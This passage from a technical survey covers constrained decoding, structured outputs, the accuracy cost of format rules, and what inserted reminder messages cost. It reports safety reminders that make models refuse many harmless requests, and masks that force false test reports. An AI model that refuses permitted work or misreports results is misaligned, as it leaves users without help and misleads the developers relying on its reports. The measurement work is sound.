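Park and colleagues use the term *grammar-aligned decoding* for producing valid outputs in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns them. Their method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking, so its first estimate of $c$ is 1 for every permitted token. After each output, it works backwards through the tokens, calculates how much probability the mask removed, and lowers its estimates of $c$ accordingly.

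Suppose the endings in the earlier example are one token long. If the first output takes the a route, ASAp updates its estimate of $c$ there to 0.01. Its estimate for b is still 1, so the probability of a in the next output is $0.009/(0.009 + 0.1)$, or 8.3%. Once an output has also taken the b route, the probability rises to the correct value, 9.1%.

Longer outputs have many more possible token sequences, and ASAp learns only about those it has sampled. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per task from Mistral-7B, and on some tasks the proportions barely improved. On one programming task where they did improve, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs, while masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct programs, while masking produced 363.

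Later methods try to get closer to the right proportions with fewer samples. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked output, cut it at a random point and generate a new ending under the mask. They then keep the old or new version, with odds that depend on the model's probabilities for both. The simplest form of the method rewrites the whole output at each step. It always accepts a proposed switch from a to b in the example, and accepts a proposed switch back once in 90 times. The share of a falls from 90% towards 9%, but is still 34% after ten steps.

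Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, generate several partial outputs in parallel. They weight each one by the $Z_t$ values from its steps, then copy those with high weights and drop those with low ones. With 100 partial outputs, about 90 would start with a and 10 with b. The weights come to $90 \times 0.01 = 0.9$ for a and $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ for b, which gives a the correct share of 9%. With only ten, there is a 35% chance that none starts with b, and the weights cannot restore a beginning that no output has.

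*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) returns to free attempts but records every invalid beginning, including those formed by forbidden tokens the model did not pick, so that later attempts avoid them. The method produces valid outputs in exactly the right proportions, and for database queries it needed only 1.11 attempts per query. It works poorly when a grammar requires a particular token late in the output, such as at position 20, because each failure then rules out only one of a vast number of beginnings.

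An agent usually needs a single valid tool call, so a method that improves over hundreds of samples is of little use. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more suitable option, SHIM, which is trained in advance. It uses 1,000 free outputs for a grammar to fit a small model that estimates $c$ from the current state and the candidate token. SHIM takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking, whereas ASAp takes up to 20 times as long. On average, the KL divergence between its outputs and the right proportions was four to five times smaller than with masking. But a developer has to fit SHIM again for each new grammar, which is awkward when an agent's tools change between requests.

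*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model with the mask on and rewards it based on the finished output, so that the model can learn which permitted tokens lead to good outputs.

### Starting the constraint after free reasoning

If the test-report schema covers everything the agent writes, its first token has to open the object, and the agent cannot first work out whether the tests passed. A delayed constraint leaves the reasoning free. The model writes its reasoning $r$ from its own probabilities and then its answer $y$ under the mask, with the reasoning in the context:

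$$r \sim p(r \mid x) \qquad\qquad y \sim q(y \mid x, r)$$

The software needs a signal to switch the mask on. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues test, the model writes an agreed trigger token when it has finished reasoning. XGrammar-2 checks for several tags at once. If the model writes the opening tag of a call to a weather tool, for example, the software applies the grammar for that tool's arguments and lets the model return to free text when the call is complete. A developer can also call the model twice, first to answer freely and then to put the answer into the required format under a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this approach in *The Format Tax*, and also tested having the model write a reasoning trace before the formatted answer. Each approach recovered most of the accuracy that models lose when they must reason and format at once.

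Letting the model reason freely before it writes JSON should also reduce the distortion, because masking is exact when $c$ is the same for every permitted token. Once the model has reached its answer, most permitted tokens will probably lead to a valid ending. If $c$ were 0.9 after both a and b, masking and rejection sampling would both return the a route 90% of the time.

If the model never writes the trigger, the constraint doesn't take effect, so the harness should add the trigger itself when a report is required. The method also can't enforce a rule about the reasoning, because the mask is off while the model reasons.

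### Blocking tools by name

A tool call normally gives the tool's name before its arguments, so a mask on the name controls which actions an agent can choose. If the coding agent has the tools `read_file`, `edit_file`, `run_tests` and `delete_file`, the harness can block `delete_file` and permit the other three. Once the agent has written a name, the software can switch to the grammar for that tool's arguments. The permitted names can also change during a task.

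The harness could instead remove the forbidden tool's description from the context, but doing this in the middle of a task would invalidate stored computation. A mask keeps the stored computation valid, though the description stays in the context.

Tool names can cause the same distortion as a and b. Suppose the agent would call `delete_file` 60% of the time, `run_tests` 39% and `delete_branch` 1%, and the harness forbids only `delete_file`. If both deletion tools start with the token `delete`, the mask has to permit that token because `delete_branch` is allowed. The agent writes `delete` 61% of the time, and the mask then forces it to finish the name as `delete_branch`. Rejection sampling would return that call only $0.01/0.40 = 2.5\%$ of the time. Blocking one destructive action therefore makes another 61 times as common as it was without the mask. Starting each tool's name with a different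 token prevents this.

OpenDev's scripts can refuse to run a forbidden call. This takes an extra step, but the agent gets an explanation of why the call failed, which it would not get with a mask.

A mask also hides how likely the model was to make a forbidden call. The log contains only permitted calls, whether the forbidden one had a probability of 0.1% or 60%. Anyone who runs their own model can recover this information by recording $1 - Z_t$, the probability that the mask removed. In their records, Parys and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave 27.7% of its first-token probability to a command that was valid elsewhere in the prompt but could not begin the answer. A developer who saw a high value of $1 - Z_t$ at the tool name would know that the mask, rather than the instruction, was keeping the agent from using the tool.

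### What current APIs offer

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out constrained decoding for hosted models such as OpenAI's, because providers did not give customers access to the probabilities. Providers now run the mask on their own servers. OpenAI added the feature in 2024 and, according to its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, also trained its models to understand complicated schemas better. Anthropic released a public beta in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025).

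Both companies let developers constrain either the model's reply or its tool calls. For tool calls, Anthropic guarantees on its *Structured outputs* page that both names and inputs match the developer's definitions. Both companies support only part of JSON Schema. The first request with a new schema can be slow because the provider has to convert the schema into a grammar, as OpenAI's Ted Sanders explains in a comment quoted in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*.

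Hosted models offer less choice of grammar than open-weight models. Among the API models that Lee and colleagues tested, only OpenAI's supported constrained decoding for formats other than JSON. Developers who run open-weight models can use any grammar their software can compile. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running such models, include XGrammar-2.

### What a mask can guarantee

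Constrained decoding can still fail to produce valid output. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide warns that a response may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its token limit before finishing. Parys and colleagues note that even with forbidden tokens masked, a model can keep opening brackets and never complete a valid output.

A program has to check incomplete outputs against the rule fast enough to cover the whole vocabulary at every step. Loula and colleagues cite running test cases on code as an example of a check that is too slow for this. Their method can use such checks because it applies them only to the few partial outputs it is working on. A mask can ensure that the coding agent's edit has the right format, but not that the login page still works afterwards.

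Output can also have a valid form and still be false. Willard and Louf asked a small GPT-2 model what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it gave a rambling answer that put his birth in about 1895. With a pattern that allowed only "19" and two more digits, it answered 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928. A stricter grammar could require a full date and exclude 30 February, but it could not ensure that the date was correct.

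The same limit applies to actions. The harness can make it impossible for the agent to call `delete_file`, but the agent can still use `edit_file` to replace everything in a file with a blank line.

A schema that leaves out the correct answer can force the model to give a false one. In the test-report example, the model gave `null` a probability of 60%, perhaps because the test run had crashed and there was no result to report. The schema allowed only true or false, so the model wrote `true`, and the developer can't tell this from a real pass.

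A schema should therefore include a value for "unknown" or "not applicable" wherever the model may lack the information. The *Structured outputs* page from SubQ, another model provider, gives similar advice, because the model has to fill in a required field even when the input contains nothing to put there. The model also needs a way to refuse. OpenAI's service lets a refusal bypass the schema and marks it so that the developer's program can detect it. Developers who run their own mask have to add a refusal option to the grammar, or the model will have to answer where it would otherwise have refused.

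## What format rules and constrained decoding do to accuracy

A schema that leaves out the right answer forces a wrong one, but accuracy can also fall when the schema permits the right answer. This loss, called the *format tax*, is a model's accuracy when it answers freely minus its accuracy when it has to use a set format. It can come from the prompt's request for the format, which may change how the model works on the problem, or from the mask, which limits what the model can write. Studies disagree about which lowers accuracy more, partly because they differ in how they score a correct answer in a broken format.

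### An early dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with three ways of getting JSON: asking for it in the prompt, switching on a JSON mode, and having the model answer freely and then convert its answer. Models generally scored lower on reasoning tasks when the format rules were stricter.

Some of the losses had simple causes. When asked in JSON mode to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered before it had reasoned. On school maths problems, adding a schema to a request for JSON cut Claude 3 Haiku's score from 87.0% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON answers failed to parse, which may account for most of the drop. On classification tasks, JSON mode sometimes raised scores, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

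Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal in *Say What You Mean*, a reply from a company that makes constrained-decoding software. The JSON-mode prompt for the name task included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Llama-3-8B scored under 10% with that prompt. With a prompt that showed the format, it scored 73% without a mask and 77% with one.

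The objection to the prompts is sound, but the evidence that masks help is weak. The task had 150 questions, so a difference of 4 points amounts to six answers. Kurt's mask also required exactly four letters, which gave the model information about the answer as well as its format.

Kurt also rescored one set of the original free-form outputs. A strict search pattern found the right answer in 35% of them, a language model in 57%, and a looser set of patterns in 61%. The scoring method alone can therefore change measured accuracy by more than most of the effects later studies report.

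### The cost of the request and the cost of the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues separated the two possible causes. Each model answered freely, then with a prompt that requested a format, then with the same prompt plus a mask. They tested six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the benchmarks covered competition maths, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing.

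In the open models, the format request lowered accuracy on the three reasoning benchmarks by 3.9 points on average, and the decoding mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the request alone. The mask looks less important by this count than by the averages because small effects are harder to detect with a few hundred questions. The effects also varied widely. On maths problems in JSON, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy fell by 11.9 points with the request alone and by 22.8 with the mask added.

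Requesting a format may reduce accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In 71% of about 110,000 comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free one. Answers went from correct to wrong most often when the length changed most, in more than 40% of cases at the extremes. Some of these answers would have changed anyway, because each model answered each question only once, with random sampling. Adding worked examples and a description of the schema to the prompt did not remove most of the loss in accuracy.

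Writing quality also fell when five models had to write in LaTeX. A judge model scored their texts 5 to 16 points lower, and the scores stayed low after Lee and colleagues removed the markup, so the appearance of the code alone did not explain the drop.

Three of the closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format in the prompt. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. All four are weaker than today's leading models, so simply asking for JSON probably reduces a current closed model's accuracy very little. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also cites a study that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

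Masks can still lower accuracy in a model that handles format requests well. With an XML mask, GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask, and GPT-5.4 nano had no such problem with JSON. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 nano's training for structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars.

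### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Separating reasoning from formatting recovers most of the lost accuracy, whether a second call formats a free-form answer or the model writes a reasoning trace first. The table shows the average change in maths accuracy across the four formats, in points, with and without these methods in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Changes are relative to free-form answers, generated with reasoning switched on for the last column and off for the others.

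| Model | One call | Two calls | One call with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| Olmo3-7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

Two calls sometimes did better than a free answer, which separation alone would not explain. Part of the gain may come from the second call giving the model another attempt at the answer. The second call also roughly doubles the number of tokens.

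Using two calls significantly reduced accuracy in 2 of the 72 combinations, and reasoning did so in 11. Some of those 11 drops had little to do with format. For example, Olmo3-7B's score on the logic puzzles fell from 69.3% to 51.7% with reasoning switched on, even when it answered freely. On the writing tasks, two calls recovered part of the lost quality, but reasoning did not.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method that keeps both steps in one call and uses a trigger to switch on the mask. In one version, the trigger is the token that normally ends an output, so the model doesn't have to learn a new signal. When the model generates that token, the software switches on the mask and the model writes the formatted answer. In later tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens.

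In those tests, Llama3-8B solved 2.0% of the name problems when it reasoned inside a masked JSON object and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and the mask covered only the answer. That gap is unusually large. Qwen3-8B did slightly better reasoning inside the JSON object (79.6%) than reasoning freely (76.4%).

### When a mask cannot hurt

The proof by Nguyen and colleagues that a mask cannot make the correct answer less likely than in a single free attempt rests on the division by $Z_t$ at each step. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the reasoning and $y^*$ the correct answer, which is $T$ tokens long. With the mask, the probability of the whole answer is:

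$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^* \mid x, r) = \frac{P(y^* \mid x, r)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the constraint permits $y^*$, dividing by $Z_t$ cannot lower the probability of $y^*$. The probability rises only if the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at some step along the path to $y^*$. If the model would have followed the format anyway, the mask changes nothing.

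The formula also shows when a mask does worse than discarding invalid outputs and trying again. Retrying divides the answer's probability by $V$, the total probability of a valid output, so the mask does better for a particular answer only when

$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T < V$$

In the earlier example with a and b, $V$ is 0.099. On the a route, the product is 0.01, so the mask gives the answer a higher probability than retrying does. On the b route, the product is 0.9, so the mask raises the answer's probability only from 0.09 to 0.10, while retrying raises it to about 0.91. A mask is therefore a safe choice for an agent that gets one attempt at a tool call, but it may be a poor choice for a developer who can make ten attempts and check the output.

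Developers can easily break the condition that the constraint permits the correct answer. Models often wrap JSON in a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off a block of code. If the developer's program accepts fenced JSON but the grammar forbids the fence, the mask blocks outputs that the program would have counted as correct. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise developers to write schemas that allow every format they consider acceptable.

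### Building knowledge of the answer into the mask

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters and distinguished three kinds of constraint. A *format constraint* fixes only the form of the output. A *validity constraint* adds something known about the answer, such as that it must be a whole number from 0 to 999. A *reasoning constraint* controls the reasoning, for example by making it begin with a set phrase.

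When the models reasoned freely before a masked answer, format constraints usually changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Validity constraints produced larger gains. The largest was on the name task, where requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but then wrote "oya". With the constraint, it wrote "oyaa".

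Some of this gain did not require a mask, because some answers were right except for spaces between the letters, which a line of code could have removed. The missing letter is a better example of an error that called for a mask, because no clean-up program could determine which letter to add without reading the reasoning. But the method depends on knowing something about the answer in advance. A developer could limit the coding agent's file paths to files that exist, but no such rule describes a good fix for the login bug.

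When the models had to begin with "Let's think step by step", Qwen3.5-27B's score on AIME 2026 rose from 81.9% to 84.3% and Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Scores varied enough between runs that both differences could be due to chance.

A mask can reduce accuracy more clearly when it forbids the model's natural wording. In a test on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", and a mask that allowed only those two words made almost no difference. When the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing", Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%.

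### Why estimates of the mask's cost differ

Lee and colleagues found that the mask lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it raised accuracy or did not lower it. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Lee and colleagues counted a correct answer even if its format was invalid, which favours the run without the mask, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if they couldn't extract it, which favours the mask.

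The scoring rule matters because models often break the format. In *The Format Tax*, the mask raised the share of valid outputs in the open models from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the share of correct answers fell slightly. Under strict scoring, which counts invalid outputs as wrong, the same outputs would probably have shown a large gain in accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that lenient scoring would have removed much of the gain they found from masking. Llama3-8B, writing its reasoning inside a JSON object, scored 42.1% on school maths without a mask and 71.8% with one. Without the mask, only 58.7% of its outputs could be read, and about 72% of those were correct. The mask made nearly every output readable and left the accuracy of readable outputs about the same.

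*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports both scores for three models with under 2 billion parameters, so readers can see the effect of the scoring rule in a single experiment.

| Task and scoring rule | JSON requested (%) | JSON mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, correct in any form | 32.2 | 5.3 |
| Arithmetic, correct and valid | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| All five tasks, correct in any form | 19.7 | 11.0 |
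| All five tasks, correct and valid | 12.0 | 11.0 |

On the arithmetic problems, the mask lowered scores by 27 points under one rule and raised them by 2 under the other. The schema had room only for the answer, so without the mask, the models may have broken the format by working through the problem first. That would have made more of their answers correct but unusable.

A mask can also affect the reasoning, so scoring is not the whole explanation. In *The Format Tax*, the mask applied to the reasoning unless the model had a separate trace or a second call. The XML grammar also banned "<" and ">" inside the text, which a maths solution may need for an inequality. Olmo3.1-32B lost 4.1 points on maths when the prompt requested XML and 12.0 with the mask, while the JSON mask caused no loss. The ban may partly explain the larger loss with the XML mask.

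A grammar also determines where an output can end. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) points out that the 1.6-point figure combines this effect with the effect of blocking tokens.

Verma (2026) concludes in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that the decoding mask lowers accuracy more than the format request does, which is the opposite of the conclusion in *The Format Tax*. The table shows accuracy on 200 school maths problems, averaged over five runs with reasoning switched off.

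| Model | Free answer (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

The conclusion depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25.3 points to the mask. The other two models showed no format tax, since they did better with the request and the mask together than with free answers. If the Llama result holds up, it supports Verma's recommendation to test each model with and without the mask before using it.

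The mask also took computing time, which reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 5% to 21% in Verma's tests. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) describes the overhead in small models as substantial.

### Wrong answers in valid form

When a model produces broken JSON, the receiving program can reject it and retry, but a wrong answer in valid JSON passes that check. Across Ray's five tasks, the mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of outputs that were valid but wrong also rose, from 49.5% to 88.9%. The effect varied by model. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate with the mask because it had done badly when it was only prompted for JSON.

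The danger is clearer in a calendar task, where Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request into a tool call with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Every output was valid with or without the mask, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the additional errors were wrong durations. For example, when the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model booked 180 minutes, which was valid because the schema accepted any positive whole number of minutes.

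This result is hard to reconcile with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. Accuracy could not have fallen by 43 points unless the two runs used different prompts or the mask rejected correct outputs over something harmless, such as a space or a different order of fields. Ray's published prompt doesn't name fields such as `duration_minutes`, yet the unmasked model got them right every time, so it probably saw a fuller prompt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the mask itself caused the errors, though it is good evidence that a valid call can be wrong.

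Ray recommends letting a small model solve the problem before the constraint applies. In a smaller test, this gave 40.7% correct answers, compared with 26.8% when a mask allowed only the answer. Every output was valid. A mask that allowed a short explanation before the answer gave 36.5%, so letting the model reason first accounted for much of the benefit.

Making tool calls valid does little to make them correct. In Verma's tests, a schema raised the share of valid calls from Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and the schema did not change their accuracy.

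A mask can also make a model call a tool when it should not. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee gave three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters a request and ten tools. Sometimes the right response was to use none of them. The mask limited answers to the ten tool names and "None". In every test, the models chose the right tool more often with the mask than when they answered freely. But in four of six combinations of model and language, the mask made them significantly worse at declining to use a tool, by up to 29.5 points.

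Most of the improvement came from making answers readable. The mask corrected 698 failures to decline, and in 545 of these the earlier output had contained no readable answer. In an exploratory analysis, the mask did no clear harm until it blocked about half of the model's probability for the first token, and above that level the harm grew steeply. A developer could record $1 - Z_t$ at the tool name and treat a high value as a warning sign, although the threshold comes from small models on one benchmark.

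For the coding agent, a mask on tool names should therefore include an option to call no tool, and the developer should test whether the agent still uses it. The developer should also test whether the agent can still call tools when a schema constrains its written replies. Lee describes an experiment in which a JSON schema stopped open-weight models from calling tools because the grammar banned the bracket that opens a call. An agent with that schema could report that the tests had passed without being able to run them.

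## Side effects of inserted messages

A reminder uses tokens, and it can make a model refuse harmless requests or mention what the rule forbids. Attackers can also imitate its format. A reminder can't prevent an agent from using its tools, as a grammar can by mistake, because it leaves every token possible.

### What 300 tokens cost over 200 calls

Suppose the harness reminds the coding agent of its rules with a 300-token message, in a task that takes 200 model calls. If the harness adds the message at every call and keeps each copy, the context holds one copy at the first call, two at the second and 200 at the last. The final context then contains 60,000 extra tokens. Over the whole run, the number of extra tokens the model reads is

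$$300 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 200) = 300 \times \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 6{,}030{,}000$$

This total grows with the square of the number of calls, so a run twice as long adds about four times as many tokens. If the harness instead removes each copy after one call, the model processes only 200 × 300 = 60,000 extra tokens. If it adds a copy every 20 calls and keeps it, the first copy stays for 181 calls, the next for 161, and the tenth for one, so the model processes the 300-token message 910 times, or 273,000 extra tokens.

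The ranking by price is different, because providers charge much less for text they have already processed. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists three input prices per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2: $8 for ordinary input, $10 for input that the server also stores, and $0.20 for input it reads back from storage.

| Use of the reminder | Extra tokens in final context | Extra tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
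|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call, kept | 60,000 | 6,030,000 | $48.24 | $1.794 |
| Every 20 calls, kept | 3,000 | 273,000 | $2.184 | $0.084 |
| Every call, removed | 300 | 60,000 | $0.480 | $0.480 |
| Once, in the system prompt | 300 | 60,000 | $0.480 | $0.015 |

The last column assumes that each call starts within five minutes of the previous one, since stored text expires after that by default.

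With caching, a persistent reminder added every 20 calls costs about a sixth as much as a transient one added at every call, even though the model reads more than four times as many reminder tokens. The transient copy is never cached, so the developer pays the ordinary price for it each time. Keeping a cached copy in the context for another 40 calls would cost the same as showing the transient copy once.

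How much these amounts matter depends on the rest of the bill. If the agent's context averages 100,000 tokens, reading it back 200 times costs about $4. Keeping a reminder at every call would add almost 50% to that, and keeping one every 20 calls would add 2%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of stored input by 75% when it released Fable 5.1 in September. At the old price of $1 per million tokens, rereading the kept reminders would have cost $5.97 instead of $1.19.

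Even if reminder tokens are cheap, they take up space in the context window. An extra 60,000 tokens make the next compaction happen sooner, and compaction may delete the rules the reminders were meant to protect.

### Why editing the system prompt costs more

A provider can reuse stored work only up to the first change in the context. Anthropic's servers process the tool descriptions first, then the system prompt, then the messages, so after an edit to the system prompt they have to process all the messages again.

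Suppose 100,000 tokens follow a sentence that the harness could edit. Editing it means processing and storing those tokens again, which costs a dollar. Appending a 300-token message instead costs 2.3 cents, of which 2 cents is for reading the 100,000 tokens from storage. The edit is therefore more than 40 times as expensive. Claude Code follows this logic. When a user switches to its planning mode, it appends the instructions for that mode to the conversation instead of changing the system prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation.

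Developers can lose this saving without noticing. LiteLLM, which makes software that forwards requests to model providers, described an incident in which a small compatibility patch moved mid-conversation system messages to the top of the prompt. The models still answered correctly, so the tests passed, and nobody was monitoring the count of stored tokens, which was the only sign of the problem.

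Removing an old reminder also counts as a change. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a further effect on several recent Claude models, which keep their earlier reasoning in the context. The server checks that nothing before that reasoning has changed, so if the harness deletes a reminder, all the reasoning after it fails the check. A harness that uses Anthropic's one-turn reminders therefore has to resend each expired reminder unchanged, even though the model no longer sees it. For example, the harness must not update an old count of the tokens left.

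### Refusals of harmless requests

A reminder to be careful can make a model cautious even when caution is unnecessary. In an extreme case from the rerun of Thinking Intervention, a small model refused almost two thirds of the harmless requests in XSTest. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* tests for the same problem with a reminder in the prompt.

*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) gave image-editing models both feasible requests and requests that nobody could carry out. It then added to every request a reminder that the model may refuse what it cannot do. With the reminder, three models refused 40.4% to 57.5% of the infeasible requests. But the four models whose refusals rose most, including these three, also refused 17.6% to 35.6% of the feasible ones. One model, BAGEL-Canvas, refused a larger share of feasible requests (21.3%) than of infeasible ones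 (16.0%). The models that rarely refused feasible requests also rarely refused infeasible ones. Accuracy on the feasible edits fell too.

The reminder seems to have changed how readily the models refused without changing how well they could tell feasible requests from infeasible ones. It can therefore do more harm than good when most requests are feasible. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are infeasible, and a model refuses 55% of those and 17.6% of the rest, the most favourable figure for the four models. It would refuse about 28 requests correctly and 167 wrongly.

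Even a reminder that states a legitimate purpose can increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt told them they were working for a legal authority. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which models refused more when told that the user had explicit authorization. Words like "authorized" may appear mostly near risky requests in safety training, which would lead models to associate them with risk.

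The gain in safety is also uncertain. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences on six small open models from 2024. One defence was Self-Reminder, the 2023 method of surrounding a request with text about being responsible. The table shows how many unsafe XSTest requests the models accepted. Gemma-2-9B is missing because it does not support system prompts.

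| Model | No defence (%) | Self-Reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0 | 27.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0 | 18.5 |

Only Llama clearly improved, so a developer can't assume the reminder helps. Three other models had increases of four to seven requests each, which could easily be chance, so the results don't show that the reminder made those models less safe. The reminder's effect on harmless requests also varied widely between models.

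A test of a safety reminder needs harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, or a model that refuses everything will look safe. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, wrote 270 harmful instructions for a hospital robot, such as to ignore an alarm, and had a model rewrite each as a harmless instruction with similar wording and length. Across 72 models, the average violation rate was 54.4%. They tried Self-Reminder on the least safe models, and it reduced violations only modestly.

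The same design would work for the coding agent. For each task that might lead it to edit the config folder, a developer could write one that only requires reading a file there. If a reminder stops the agent from reading the folder as well as editing it, the agent will fail the second kind of task.

### Naming the forbidden word

A rule against a word might make a language model more likely to use it, since the rule puts the word in the model's context. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

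In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, first normally and then with an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana first measured *semantic pressure*, the probability that the model would give the word when nothing forbade it. Across 40,000 answers, the model used the forbidden word 5% of the time when semantic pressure was under 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more.

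The rule still helped despite these failures. In the high-pressure group, the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time without the rule, so the rule cut violations by almost half or more. Rana then compared the word's probability with and without the rule. Naming the word raised its probability in about one question in six overall, including 27% of the questions on which the model's most likely answer broke the rule and 13% of the others. More often, the rule failed because it lowered the probability too little or hardly changed it.

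The pattern was different when the model was unlikely to use the word anyway. The model's most likely answer broke the rule on 62 of 1,004 such questions, and in those cases naming the word had raised its probability by 0.41 on average. On the other 942 questions, the rule lowered the probability by only 0.02, because it was already low. Across all 1,004 questions, the rule on average left the word about as likely as before, or slightly more likely.

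The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes, so this can't explain why the rule worked in some cases and failed in others. Successes and failures differed in the last six of the model's 28 layers. When Rana replaced the internal state in those layers with the state from the run without the rule, the word became more likely where the rule had worked and less likely where it had failed.

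Rana suggests naming a category instead, such as "Do not mention any cities", but did not test this. The experiment also used only one small model and required one-word answers, which often left no good alternative to the forbidden word.

Naming the forbidden words worked much better in a freer task. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. They compared several ways of enforcing the ban on 194 Italian cards. A description complied if it contained none of the forbidden words or closely related words.

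| Method | Gemma 3 4B (%) | gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Words not mentioned | 34.0 | 24.7 |
| Words listed in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 |
| Words blocked during generation | 98.5 | 82.5 |
| Internal steering, words not mentioned | 55.7 | – |

With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b avoided the forbidden words 97.4% of the time when the prompt listed them. Listing the words helped far more than it primed the models to use them, and it worked much better than steering Gemma away from the same concepts without mentioning them. However, the list may have made the descriptions overcautious. When Gemma guessed the target from its own descriptions, its ten most likely answers included the right word for 11.3% of the descriptions written with the list in the prompt. The figure was 17.0% when software let Gemma write freely and backed up whenever it used a forbidden word. With gpt-oss-20b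 as the guesser, the figures were 3.6% and 8.8%.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claims of a rebound. They told nine open models not to mention something, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next. It was usually more likely soon after the rule than much later. But they mainly compared the word's likelihood soon after the rule with its likelihood later, rather than with a prompt that had no rule. A word is often more likely shortly after any mention of it, so the result doesn't show that the prohibition backfired. Several of the models, such as GPT-2 Small, also hadn't been trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest, showed little or no rebound.

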